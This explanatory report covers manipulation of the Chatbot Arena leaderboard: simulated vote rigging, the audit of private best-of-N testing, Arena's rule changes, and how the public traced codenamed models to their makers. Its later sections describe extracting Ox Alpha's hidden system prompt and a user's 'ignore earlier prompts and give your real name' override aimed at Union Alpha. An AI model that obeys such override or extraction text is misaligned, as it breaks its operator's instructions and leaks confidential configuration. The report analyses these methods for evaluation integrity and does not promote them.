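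These figures describe the worst case and don't estimate what an attack would require, because an attacker can't delete other people's votes or choose which past results were surprising. Removing votes at random did much less harm. When the researchers randomly removed 1% of the text votes (about 575), the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials.

In every case Huang and colleagues examined, the decisive votes involved at least one of the two models that changed places, but Min and colleagues moved a target model in the ranking using only votes between other models. The results are compatible because Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes, and a vote on one of the two models usually affects the gap between them most directly. An attacker votes in battles that don't include the target because the site supplies so many of them.

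### How the simulations differ from the live site

The simulations mostly assume that every model is equally likely to appear, but Arena has favored new models to collect votes on them quickly. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to start 100 battles on the live site and voted "tie" in each to avoid distorting the ranking. About 20% of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models, which their developer released two days later. Each therefore appeared in about one battle in five, compared with one in 65 in the largest simulation. At the higher rate, 696 useful votes would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000.

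New models also have few votes on record, so each adversarial vote moves them further. Manipulating a model's rank therefore probably takes the fewest votes just after the model arrives. Its developer is best placed to do this because, as Singh and colleagues point out, Arena tells developers when testing begins and which alias their model will have. An early lead would shrink as honest votes came in, but it might last long enough for a launch announcement or a bet.

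The simulations also usually assume a fixed pool of models, while Arena keeps adding new models and removing old ones. With more models in rotation, an attack requires more interactions and the attacker has more models to recognize. A new model can also take a rank that the attacker has already cast votes to reach.

All the simulations rely on Bradley–Terry ratings, which don't describe votes perfectly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that battles between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predicted. Correcting for this and similar effects barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Errors in predicting individual battles also matter less when a simulation calculates ranks, because Arena itself uses Bradley–Terry and the simulation can calculate them much as the site does.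 The errors matter more when a simulation uses the ratings to generate honest voters' choices.

None of the vote and interaction counts reflect account limits, bot checks or the removal of suspicious votes. A single simulated attacker can start 206,000 battles without interruption. The simulations also assume that the existing votes are honest and that nobody notices the attack. Min and colleagues addressed some of these limitations by adding 100,000 votes from other users. This reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place, but the test didn't simulate a site trying to stop the attack.

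The counts also depend heavily on which votes the researchers start from. With the same target-only strategy, raising a model from fifth to first took 206,000 interactions in one simulation and 45,800 in Cho and Kim's. The models and the gaps between them were different, and Cho and Kim's data had less than a tenth as many votes. Their target appeared more often, in about one battle in 27, which implies a pool of fewer than 60 models. Cho and Kim warn that their counts show relative risk, not the exact number of interactions an attack on a live site would take. Within one simulation, every strategy is tested on the same votes and models, with the same safeguards missing, so a comparison between strategies, such as the halving of interactions for o3, is more reliable than either of the two totals behind it.

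## What audits of live leaderboards found

Simulations estimate what an attacker could do to a ranking, so evidence of what people have done has to come from the live site. The largest audit of Arena, by Singh and colleagues, found that developers exploited anonymity without any false votes, by testing many codenamed models in private and publishing a score for only the one they released. The audit did not look for adversarial voting, but press coverage blurred the difference. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* described the leaderboard as "frequently manipulated" by powerful companies, which readers could easily take to mean vote rigging.

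### How the auditors traced codenamed models

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, which they disclose in the paper. In a passage that Willison quoted, they say the study began after Cohere noticed that one of its models appeared in unusually few battles. When Cohere asked Arena about it in November 2024, it learned that some developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere had a reason to be critical, but as a competitor on Arena it also had data that other outsiders lack, including the prompts Arena had sent to its models, and the researchers could use that data.

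According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, anyone could audit the leaderboard using the data Arena released. That data left out battles with private models, however, so the auditors had to collect their own. Between January and March 2025, their program started 5,864 battles on the live site, about 150 a day. In each battle it took four steps:

1. It asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who trained them.
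2. It asked something very easy, such as the capital of England, so that both answers would be equally good.
3. It voted for a tie, and the site then revealed each model's name or codename.
4. It stored the codename together with the model's answer to the first question.

The auditors asked codenamed models to identify themselves and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. They did this to expose private testing. Arena discards votes cast after a model names itself, so the question also kept the auditors' own votes out of the ranking.

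The auditors traced 64 codenamed models to their developers this way and could not identify the developers of another 14. Meta had 27 in the months before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. In about 500 further battles on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, the auditors found 16 more from Meta.

The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Answers from "Enigma" named Google 220 times, and answers from "kronus" named Meta 73 times. Seven of Meta's 27 models, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", were identified from between one and four answers each. An answer of "Llama" is also weaker evidence than most, because anyone can download Llama and train it further. Nvidia's "march-chatbot", for example, identified itself as "Llama Nemotron", which Nvidia had built on Meta's model. Some of the systems Arena was testing for itself answered as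 ChatGPT or a Google model, and the auditors assigned these correctly only because the codenames matched a published Arena project.

Even without the seven doubtful cases, Meta would have 20 codenamed models, twice as many as Google. LMArena disputed several other claims in the audit but not this count.

Meta may stand out partly because the auditors happened to be watching just before one of its big releases. There are hints that other companies had done the same earlier. An experimental Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini model retook first place a day later. Singh and colleagues think Google is unlikely to have done this without testing several variants at once.

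### Why the best of several scores is too high

A model's measured rating depends partly on which voters and prompts it happened to get. A developer who tests several variants and publishes the highest score will therefore tend to publish one that was lucky. If r₁ to r_N are the measured ratings of N similar variants, then

average of the highest of r₁, …, r_N > average of any single r

whenever N is at least 2 and the measurements vary at all.

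Suppose a developer submits two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200 and publishes only the higher score. Each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. Both copies score 1,190 a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one scores 1,210. The published score therefore averages 0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210 = 1,205, which is five points too high. With ten copies, the chance that none scores 1,210 is 1 in 1,024.

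On Arena, the size of the effect depends mainly on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues derive the typical error of a rating from n votes, for a model facing equally strong opponents:

typical error ≈ 347 / √n

The estimated error in a model's score is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. The auditors multiply this error by √(2 ln N) to estimate how much a developer gains from testing N identical copies. For 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, the estimated gain is 17.7 points. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain when N is this small, and the exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14 points. LMArena simulated the same case and reported about 11 points, so the two sides nearly agree on how much of the gain is luck.

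### The argument over 100 points

The public argument was about a much larger number, from a simulation in an early version of the audit, in which testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that this increase came almost entirely from an assumption about how much the variants differed in quality, and that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with luck.

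Singh's team revised the simulation so that it generates battles and fits Bradley–Terry ratings to them. The simulated gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text and an appendix of the revised paper. A summary box in the same version still lists 100 points for ten variants, a figure best ignored. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference gives no simulated gain.

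Arena's distinction between quality and luck is valid. In an example from one of the paper's appendices, 50 variants have true ratings that typically differ from their average by 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the top scorer's measured rating would be about 47 points above that average. Roughly 43 of those points would come from the model being better and 4 from luck. Arena argued that a benchmark is meant to pick out the best model. In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

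Private testing can still mislead people who use the leaderboard to compare companies. Suppose one developer's variants average 1,190 and a competitor's average 1,200, with the same spread in quality. If the first developer tests ten variants and publishes the best, its score will average about 1,222, well ahead of the competitor's if the competitor enters one typical model. The leaderboard would rank those two models correctly, but the competitor might have had a 1,230 model among its own candidates without knowing which one it was.

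The top two models were only seven points apart, so a lucky bonus of 4 to 14 points could decide which came first.

### Two tests on the live site

The auditors also tried best-of-N submission themselves, using Cohere models that answer questions about images.

| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B, two identical copies | 1,052 (±21/22) | 1,069 (±19/23) | 4 |
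| Aya Vision 32B, two different variants | 1,059 (±18/23) | 1,097 (±29/25) | 9 |

LMArena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. This is statistically sound. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. LMArena's scores for the copies, 1,054 and 1,069, differ slightly from the audit's. It also complained that the audit had left out the margins, which the revised paper includes.

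But the overlap does not refute the complaint that developers can benefit from ordinary noise. A developer who submitted these two copies and released the second would rank four places higher than by releasing the first.

The second pair differed by 38 points, a gap that would turn up only about 3% of the time if the two variants were equally good. Its margins also overlap, but two margins can overlap slightly even when the difference is probably real. This test therefore shows the other part of the gain, which comes from finding out which candidate voters prefer. With only one pair of each kind, neither test can show how much developers gain on average.

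Margins of error for individual models also don't show whether the top model is the best one, because its first place is partly due to luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at ICML 2026, examined this problem in rankings based on answer keys. On data modeled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the reported winner was actually the best model in 0% to 58% of repeated trials, depending on the benchmark. These figures don't apply to Arena, which has different data, but any ranking of many close competitors has the same problem. Best-of-N submission adds another round of selection before models reach the leaderboard.

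### Who could test privately

Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed practice that favored a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

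Neither side is entirely right about access to private testing. There is no evidence that LMArena turned anyone away. But in the same reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing policy didn't. The auditors found no private models from academic laboratories, and Cohere had submitted none before it learned of the practice. Some of Cohere's later submissions were part of the audit's own experiments, so those are weak evidence of how widely developers knew of the option.

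Larger companies build more models, so they would test more of them under any rule that set no limit. Every company may have been equally free to use the rule, but those that knew about it and had many models to test got most of the benefit.

### Prompts as a second reward

Private testing also gives developers data. When a model runs through its developer's own API, the developer receives every prompt sent to the model from Arena. Increasing the number of Cohere variants from one to three raised the share of prompts the company collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

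LMArena objected that the audit put open models at 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. The audit counted fully open-source models separately from "open-weight" models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licenses set conditions. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models to the 8.8% gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

Old prompts are useful to developers because people submit the same ones again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, the auditors trained three versions of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena.

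| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on the MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly, so the model had become better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts taken from Arena, and an AI model judges the answers. LMArena objected that no humans had voted, so the result did not show a 112% improvement on Arena itself. The objection succeeded, and the NeurIPS abstract now attributes the 112% to ArenaHard. The experiment still suggests that Arena data is valuable, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they train on.

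The auditors also found large differences in how often models appeared. On January 31, 2025, a Google model codenamed "enigma" was in 52 of the 152 battles they sampled, or 34%. The highest daily rate for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

The auditors also complained that Arena had quietly stopped showing some models. During seven weeks in spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A model removed early keeps a rating based on the prompts people were submitting at the time. In a simulation with four models, the auditors changed the mix of tasks halfway through and removed one model at the same time, and the final ranking changed. The simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but it doesn't show that this happened on Arena.

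### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, shortly after the tests that the auditors observed. Its Maverick model entered Arena in second place. Meta had tuned the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation. The downloadable version was a different model, and users were puzzled that it seemed worse than some models ranked below Maverick.

In the statement Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so people could judge the answers themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site so it could be rated separately.

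As far as anyone knows, voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, so new votes would only have confirmed its high rating. In best-of-N submission, by contrast, new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. The experimental model's score was misleading because readers took it to describe a model they could use.

The episode also weakens Arena's argument that picking the voters' favorite means picking the best model, because a company can tune a model to win votes and then choose to sell a different one. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the experimental version was one of the 27 codenamed variants.

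### How Arena changed its rules

Arena promised several changes after the audit, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the later rules.

| Subject | What LMArena said in 2025 | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several variants | Open to all, and a future policy would say so | Open to all, if the site has room |
| Scores based on pre-release votes | "Provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel | "Preliminary" for every model tested anonymously, until it has "enough" fresh votes |
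| Retired models | Arena would mark them clearly | Arena keeps a public list |
| Unreleased variants | No published score | No published score |

The label for early scores now covers more models, but the rule no longer specifies how many new votes a model needs. It also doesn't specify whether pre-release votes stay in the calculation. If Arena dropped them, any bonus a model got from them by luck would disappear at once. If they stay, the bonus shrinks slowly as new votes come in. A model with an 11-point bonus from 3,000 private votes would still have 6.6 points of it after 2,000 new ones, nearly the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

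The 2026 rules also let a test end after as few as 1,000 votes, although Arena says it typically collects more. Arena estimates that at 1,000 votes, the bonus from testing 50 identical copies would be about 19 points, up from 11.

A separate rule addresses the Maverick problem. Developers may now get a leaderboard score up to two weeks before a model is generally available, but they must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. Arena can't inspect a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the rule depends largely on developers telling the truth or users noticing a difference.

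Once a public model enters testing, Arena will not stop the test or withhold the result, so the developer can't hide a bad score. But developers can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena still doesn't publish how many variants they tried. Best-of-N submission, in which a developer tests several variants and keeps the best, therefore remains possible before release.

### Has anyone rigged the votes?

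Private testing is well documented, but vote rigging on Arena is not. In January 2025, Arena stated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* that it knew of no attempt, and there seems to have been no confirmed case since then on Arena or any similar voting site for AI models.

In at least one unconfirmed case, a person claimed in an online forum to have used a program to move Arena's ranking and made money by betting on the result. Readers of the post put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. Arena replied that it had several layers of protection, that a simple script would not get past them, and that an attacker might not notice the site discarding their votes. Moderators then removed the post, which one reader said was at Arena's request. Arena described its defenses in general terms and apparently did not say whether it had discarded these particular votes. The poster may have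 rigged the ranking, or Arena may have discarded the votes and the poster won the bets by luck.

Betting on Arena's rankings creates a financial motive to manipulate them. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* records $447,000 in trading by 531 people on whether Mistral would lead the ranking at noon on December 31, 2025. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a similar Polymarket bet that will settle at noon Eastern time on December 31, 2026. Castle sells bot protection, so it has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but it reports no actual manipulation of Arena.

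Castle describes a suspicious case from June 2026, when a song by Malcolm Todd briefly reached first place on Spotify's US chart while people on the prediction market Kalshi were betting on whether it would. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already settled the bets using the original chart. People who had backed the song could have made about 20 times their stake. Nobody has shown that a bettor bought the streams. A correction to an Arena ranking could also come too late to affect bets that depend on the ranking at a fixed hour.

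Fake voting is routine on larger sites. Castle reports that Reddit said in July 2026 that it was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit votes are much easier to target than Arena votes, because voters can see which post they are voting on. But it would be surprising if nobody had tried something similar on Arena.

### Why the silence is weak evidence

If someone had rigged Arena's votes, the public would probably not have heard about it. The simulated attacks on top models needed a few hundred to a few thousand votes, and Arena had collected 82 million by mid-2026. A single adversarial vote is also hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

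Outsiders have little data to search for manipulation, because Arena releases only part of its data and first removes suspicious votes, the ones an investigator would want to see. Singh and colleagues gave this as the reason they could not study adversarial voting, even with Cohere's privileged access. Their own program started nearly 6,000 battles over three months. They kept the volume low and avoided affecting the ranking, but a patient attacker could work at the same pace.

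The people who would know about an attack have reasons to keep quiet. A developer caught rigging votes would lose far more in reputation than it gained in rank, and a bettor with a working method would want to use it again. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, so announcing a successful attack would hurt its business. It might also prefer not to tell attackers which votes it had caught.

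The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no attacker has moved a model's rank. For a rough calculation, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that this has happened at least once, and a 20% chance that the public would have learned of it if it had. Having heard of no such attack, they should lower their estimate only to about 44%, which is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5).

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against large, crude attacks than against small ones. Hundreds of thousands of extra votes for one model would be as hard to miss as the streams on Spotify, and a model that kept an undeserved high rank would puzzle users, as Maverick did within days. Slight vote manipulation between closely matched models would leave no such signs, but it could decide first place or a bet.

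## Codenamed models and how well the public guessed their makers

When an unreleased model appears under a codename, people try to guess who made it. The developer usually identifies itself within days or weeks, so the guesses can be checked. In six well-known cases from 2024 to 2026, the leading public guess was right four times and wrong twice. The correct guesses relied mostly on hints from the companies or on technical traces that a voting site like Arena hides.

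### Two early cases on Arena

In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Arena and impressed users, most of whom correctly guessed that OpenAI had made it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that he had a soft spot for gpt2, and later posted the name of a second model, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Many people expected GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but on May 13 OpenAI released GPT-4o and said it had tested a version on Arena as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot".

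An image editor called "nano-banana" attracted similar attention on Arena in August 2025. Google employees posted about bananas, users guessed that Google had made the model, and on August 26 the company released it as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Because staff had hinted at the maker in both cases, the correct guesses are weak evidence that people can recognize a developer from a model's output.

### The 2026 releases

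Many of the best-known codenamed models of 2026 appeared on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. Users there deliberately select the codenamed model and only its developer is secret, so the comparison is not blind. Unlike Arena's voters, they also see token counts, error messages and settings. According to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had tested models this way before Chinese developers made it a regular way to reach programmers abroad.

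Pony Alpha was released on February 6, free and without a named developer, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Posts online had already predicted that the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, would release GLM-5 that month. Two days after the launch, davedean (2026), in *Identifying Pony Alpha*, reasoned that OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely candidates because both had just released models, and set out to compare Pony Alpha's tokenizer with those of the remaining companies. A tokenizer comparison can identify a family of models but not a version, so the expected release date was needed to identify the version. Zhipu confirmed the guess five days after the launch, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

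The public did worse with Hunter Alpha, which arrived on March 11. Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) reported a week later that developers were split between DeepSeek's V4 and Zhipu's GLM-6. The model's listing advertised a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, and many people were waiting for a large new model from DeepSeek. But Dear Hueman (2026), citing Reuters, noted that Hunter Alpha came from Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. It was an early version of MiMo-V2-Pro. The DeepSeek theory relied on timing and advertised size, which aren't specific to one company.

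凤凰网 reports who made two models released in April but not what people had guessed, so neither can count as a hit or a miss. Elephant Alpha was Ling-2.6-flash, from the Chinese company Ant's Inclusion AI team. HappyHorse, a video model, took first place on Artificial Analysis's blind video leaderboard, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. Alibaba claimed it a few days later. Unlike an unreleased model on Arena, HappyHorse topped a public ranking while its maker was still secret, and the ranking itself became news.

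### Ox Alpha: the right company but the wrong model

Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026. It accepted text, images and video, and was free for a week. Within a day, Ben Davis, an independent researcher, had compared it with known models and was "99% sure" that it belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5 series. *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* (李) describes the main tests.

| Test | Ox Alpha's result | Comparison with other models |
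|---|---|---|
| Token counts for 25 prompts | GLM-5.3's count plus 75, every time | Exact match with GLM-5.3 apart from the constant |
| Token counts for four videos | About 147 tokens per second of video | Identical to GLM-5V-Turbo, unlike MiMo v2.5, Qwen 3.8 Max and the older GLM-4.6V |
| Audio input | Refused | Same as GLM-5V, while MiMo v2.5 accepts audio |
| Emoji | About 1.3 per 1,000 characters | Close to GLM and Qwen, while Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none |
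| Speed | Within about 6% of GLM-5V-Turbo | Davis inferred a similar size |

The constant of 75 tokens suggests that the provider added the same hidden text to every request. The marketing agency DEJAN got the model to reveal a 56-word system prompt, which told it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha" from an undisclosed organization. With punctuation, 56 English words are roughly 75 tokens, so this prompt may well account for the constant.

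The text match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. One prompt was needed to set the unknown constant, which leaves 24 tests. If an unrelated tokenizer had an even chance of matching each count, it would match all 24 about once in 17 million tries. A more serious possibility is that another company built on one of Zhipu's downloadable models and kept its tokenizer. The video match makes this less likely, since the other company would also have needed Zhipu's way of processing video. The audio and emoji results are weak evidence, because many models refuse audio and a developer can change how often a model uses emoji with a line in the system prompt.

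Davis's report did not settle who made the model. On August 22, Constantin (2026) wrote in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Zhipu was the leading candidate but that a rival analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft's MAI models. The analyst Andrew Curran thought people had become "less sure of anything" overnight. Others had suggested Google's Gemini, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Better evidence came on August 24 from the research firm CTGT, whose work The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* summarizes. CTGT sent Ox Alpha 11 short texts, including Thai, Arabic, Korean and emoji, and all 11 token counts matched the GLM-5 vocabulary. The maximum temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, was exactly 1.0, which matched Zhipu's documented range and ruled out Google, OpenAI and xAI. Ox Alpha also returned the same unusual error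 message about incorrect role information that Zhipu's own servers return for GLM models. Such a message normally comes from the software around a model, so it helps rule out another company running a modified GLM on its own servers.

DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* describes two other methods. When researchers fed the model its own hidden instructions, it admitted to being GLM. They also compared its writing with that of known models using normalized compression distance, which measures how much two texts have in common by compressing them. If C is the size of a compressed file and xy is the two texts joined together, then

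distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

A compression program such as gzip saves space by storing repeated passages only once. Suppose two texts each compress to 10 kilobytes. The joined file might compress to 14 kilobytes if they share many phrases, a distance of 0.4, or to 19 kilobytes if they share almost nothing, a distance of 0.9. Like the word-count detectors, this method can only find the nearest model among those compared.

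On August 26, Zhipu confirmed that it had made Ox Alpha. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now identifies the model as GLM-5.3-Flash, and TechNode reported the same when Zhipu released the model's weights.

Davis correctly guessed which company made Ox Alpha but was wrong about the model. He inferred that its design was similar to that of GLM-5V-Turbo, which has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, because the two ran at nearly the same speed. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, that model has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion at a time. Speed is a poor guide to size because it also depends on the hardware and on how many people are using the model.

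Davis also thought Ox Alpha was clearly stronger than GLM-5.3 and probably a next-generation model, partly because it had solved 8 of 10 software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. With so few tasks, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. 凤凰网 reported that users measured a rate of about 63% in a larger test, nearly the same as the 62% Davis had listed for GLM-5.3.

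The exact name circulated before the confirmation, but apparently as a tip. Tabbit (2026), a software company's site, quoted a post on X by Di Zhang, "Source: OxAlpha is GLM-5.3-Flash from Zhipu", and classed it as unofficial at the time.

### Union Alpha: wrong guesses from similar evidence

OpenRouter listed Union Alpha on September 16, three weeks after Zhipu claimed Ox Alpha. A day later, the financial news site 华尔街见闻 published *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*, which collected guesses that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, a new Claude Opus, Zhipu's GLM 5.4, Alibaba's Qwen and an unnamed model from the French company Mistral.

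A user called KC made the fullest case that Union Alpha was GPT-6 Luna. It wrote like GPT, and Altman had just announced a big release for that week. When KC added an instruction to ignore earlier prompts and give its real name, it answered that it was ChatGPT, from OpenAI. It also answered a sensitive question directly in both Chinese and English, which KC took as a sign that it wasn't a Chinese model.

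Nearly the same trick had produced a true answer from Ox Alpha, but KC's result was weak evidence because models often misidentify themselves as ChatGPT. The argument from censorship was also weak, because a few direct answers can't rule out a Chinese developer. CTGT had found that Ox Alpha, a Chinese model, answered questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan much as an American model would. Its restrictions were concentrated in seven topics, mostly about Xi Jinping and domestic politics.

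The tokenizer tests gave conflicting results. One user found an exact match with GLM models from GLM-5 onward, and another concluded that the model belonged to the Qwen family. KC found that 13 of 21 short tests matched Meta's Llama 3, but the token count could change when KC sent the same text twice. KC suspected that the provider was deliberately scrambling the counts, though a metering fault could have the same effect. If the scrambling was deliberate, a developer can easily block the method that had worked best on Ox Alpha.

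Skeptics had good objections to both leading theories. One noted that Union Alpha lacked formatting markers typical of OpenAI's models. Another argued that GLM 5.4 would accept about a million tokens, not Union Alpha's 262,000, and was unlikely to appear so soon after the last GLM release. The same person then guessed Mistral, which was also wrong.

OpenRouter's *Stealth* (2026) identifies Union Alpha as Pareto, a model from a company called Unbiased. None of the guesses in 华尔街见闻's article mentioned Unbiased. Eliminating candidates can't lead to the right developer if that developer was never on the list, and laboratory classifiers have the same problem with unfamiliar models.

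The tokenizer results might still reflect how Pareto works. If Unbiased built it on another company's open model, or sent requests to several models, a user could have identified an underlying model correctly and still named the wrong developer. OpenRouter's disclosure doesn't cover whether Unbiased did either.

### The record so far

| Codename | Platform | Main evidence | Leading guess | Disclosed maker and model | Right company? |
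|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot (2024) | Arena | Style, Altman's posts | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 | OpenAI, GPT-4o | Yes |
| nano-banana (2025) | Arena | Employees' posts | Google | Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Yes |
| Pony Alpha | OpenRouter | Expected release, tokenizer | Zhipu, GLM-5 | Zhipu, GLM-5 | Yes |
| Hunter Alpha | OpenRouter | Timing, advertised size | DeepSeek V4 or Zhipu GLM-6 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro | No |
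| HappyHorse | Artificial Analysis | – | – | Alibaba, HappyHorse | – |
| Elephant Alpha | OpenRouter | – | – | Ant, Ling-2.6-flash | – |
| Ox Alpha | OpenRouter | Text and video tokens, error message | Zhipu, new GLM-5 model | Zhipu, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes |
| Union Alpha | OpenRouter | Style, stated name, conflicting token counts | OpenAI GPT-6 or Zhipu GLM 5.4 | Unbiased, Pareto | No |

With four correct guesses out of six, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%, even if the six models were a random sample. They are far from random, because people remember the models that caused the most excitement, and well-known models attract more testers and leaks than obscure ones. The researchers who audited Arena in early 2025 avoided this problem by recording every codenamed model they encountered, but most of their attributions were never officially confirmed.

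Among thousands of users, someone will usually name the right company, and that person's post spreads after the disclosure. A fair test would need guesses recorded in advance with stated confidence levels. Davis's 99% forecast meets that standard, but it is only one forecast. Few people would still be quoting an equally confident but incorrect forecast, such as one that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's.

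Wrong guesses can also be repeated as fact after the real maker is known. Five months after the public learned that Hunter Alpha was Xiaomi's, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* considered DeepSeek a candidate, partly on the claim that V4 had debuted as "Hunter Alpha". The article cited matching tokenizers and video processing as evidence for Zhipu, yet its headline described Ox Alpha as a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even correct guesses can mislead people about later models. 华尔街见闻 observed that the Ox Alpha disclosure encouraged people to look for another GLM model when Union Alpha appeared.

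Correct guesses based on leaks are hard to distinguish from those based on analysis. Someone who has heard the answer privately can publish a tokenizer test that supports it, and readers will credit the test. Companies can also deliberately make their models easier to identify, as Altman and Google's employees seem to have done, because people soon lose interest in a model nobody can identify.

Some codenamed models never attract wide speculation about their makers. Space Bunny Alpha, listed on September 23, turned out to be MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. OpenRouter added Crouton Alpha on November 3 and described its developer only as a third party that chose to remain anonymous. A full count of codenamed models would have to include cases like these.

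### Why developers hide their names

Anonymity gives developers feedback that is less affected by the brand. Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, said the aim of an earlier test was to see how people used and judged a model without knowing who made it. This benefit can disappear quickly. Davis publicly linked Ox Alpha to Zhipu after one day, so many later users probably believed they were judging a Zhipu model.

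A wrong guess can even attract users to a model because of another company's reputation. Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha processed more than 160 billion tokens in about a week, and some of its users presumably came hoping to try DeepSeek V4. Xiaomi might have attracted fewer of them under its own name.

The publicity is valuable in any case. While it was anonymous, Ox Alpha more than doubled DeepSeek's usage on OpenRouter, and The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, called it the biggest launch in the marketplace's history. But the model was free, so high usage is poor evidence of quality. 凤凰网 argued that a mysterious codename can draw more interest than an ordinary announcement when programmers have heard of a company but never tried it.

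Developers also learn how a model performs on real work, which helps them find faults and set prices. Some may also train on the data they collect. According to Hunter Alpha's listing, the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Ox Alpha's provider kept prompts and answers but promised not to train on them, while OpenCode, a programming tool that offered the same model, advertised that nobody would retain any data. Users had to decide which statement to believe without knowing which company was behind the model. 凤凰网 quoted a complaint that businesses can't finish a compliance review before an anonymous model disappears.

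### Bets and share prices

Prediction markets that settle on Arena's ranking give people another reason to identify codenamed models early. If a strong unreleased model appears on Arena and a bettor works out which company made it, the bettor can buy contracts on that company before the price rises. In the market on Mistral, trading averaged about $840 a person.

Identifying a model's maker doesn't guarantee a profitable bet. Suppose a bettor is 90% sure which company made a model, sees a 60% chance that the company will release it before the market settles, and thinks it would then have a 50% chance of taking first place. The chance of winning with this model is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. If a contract that pays one dollar already costs 30 cents, it may not be worth buying unless the company could also win with another model.

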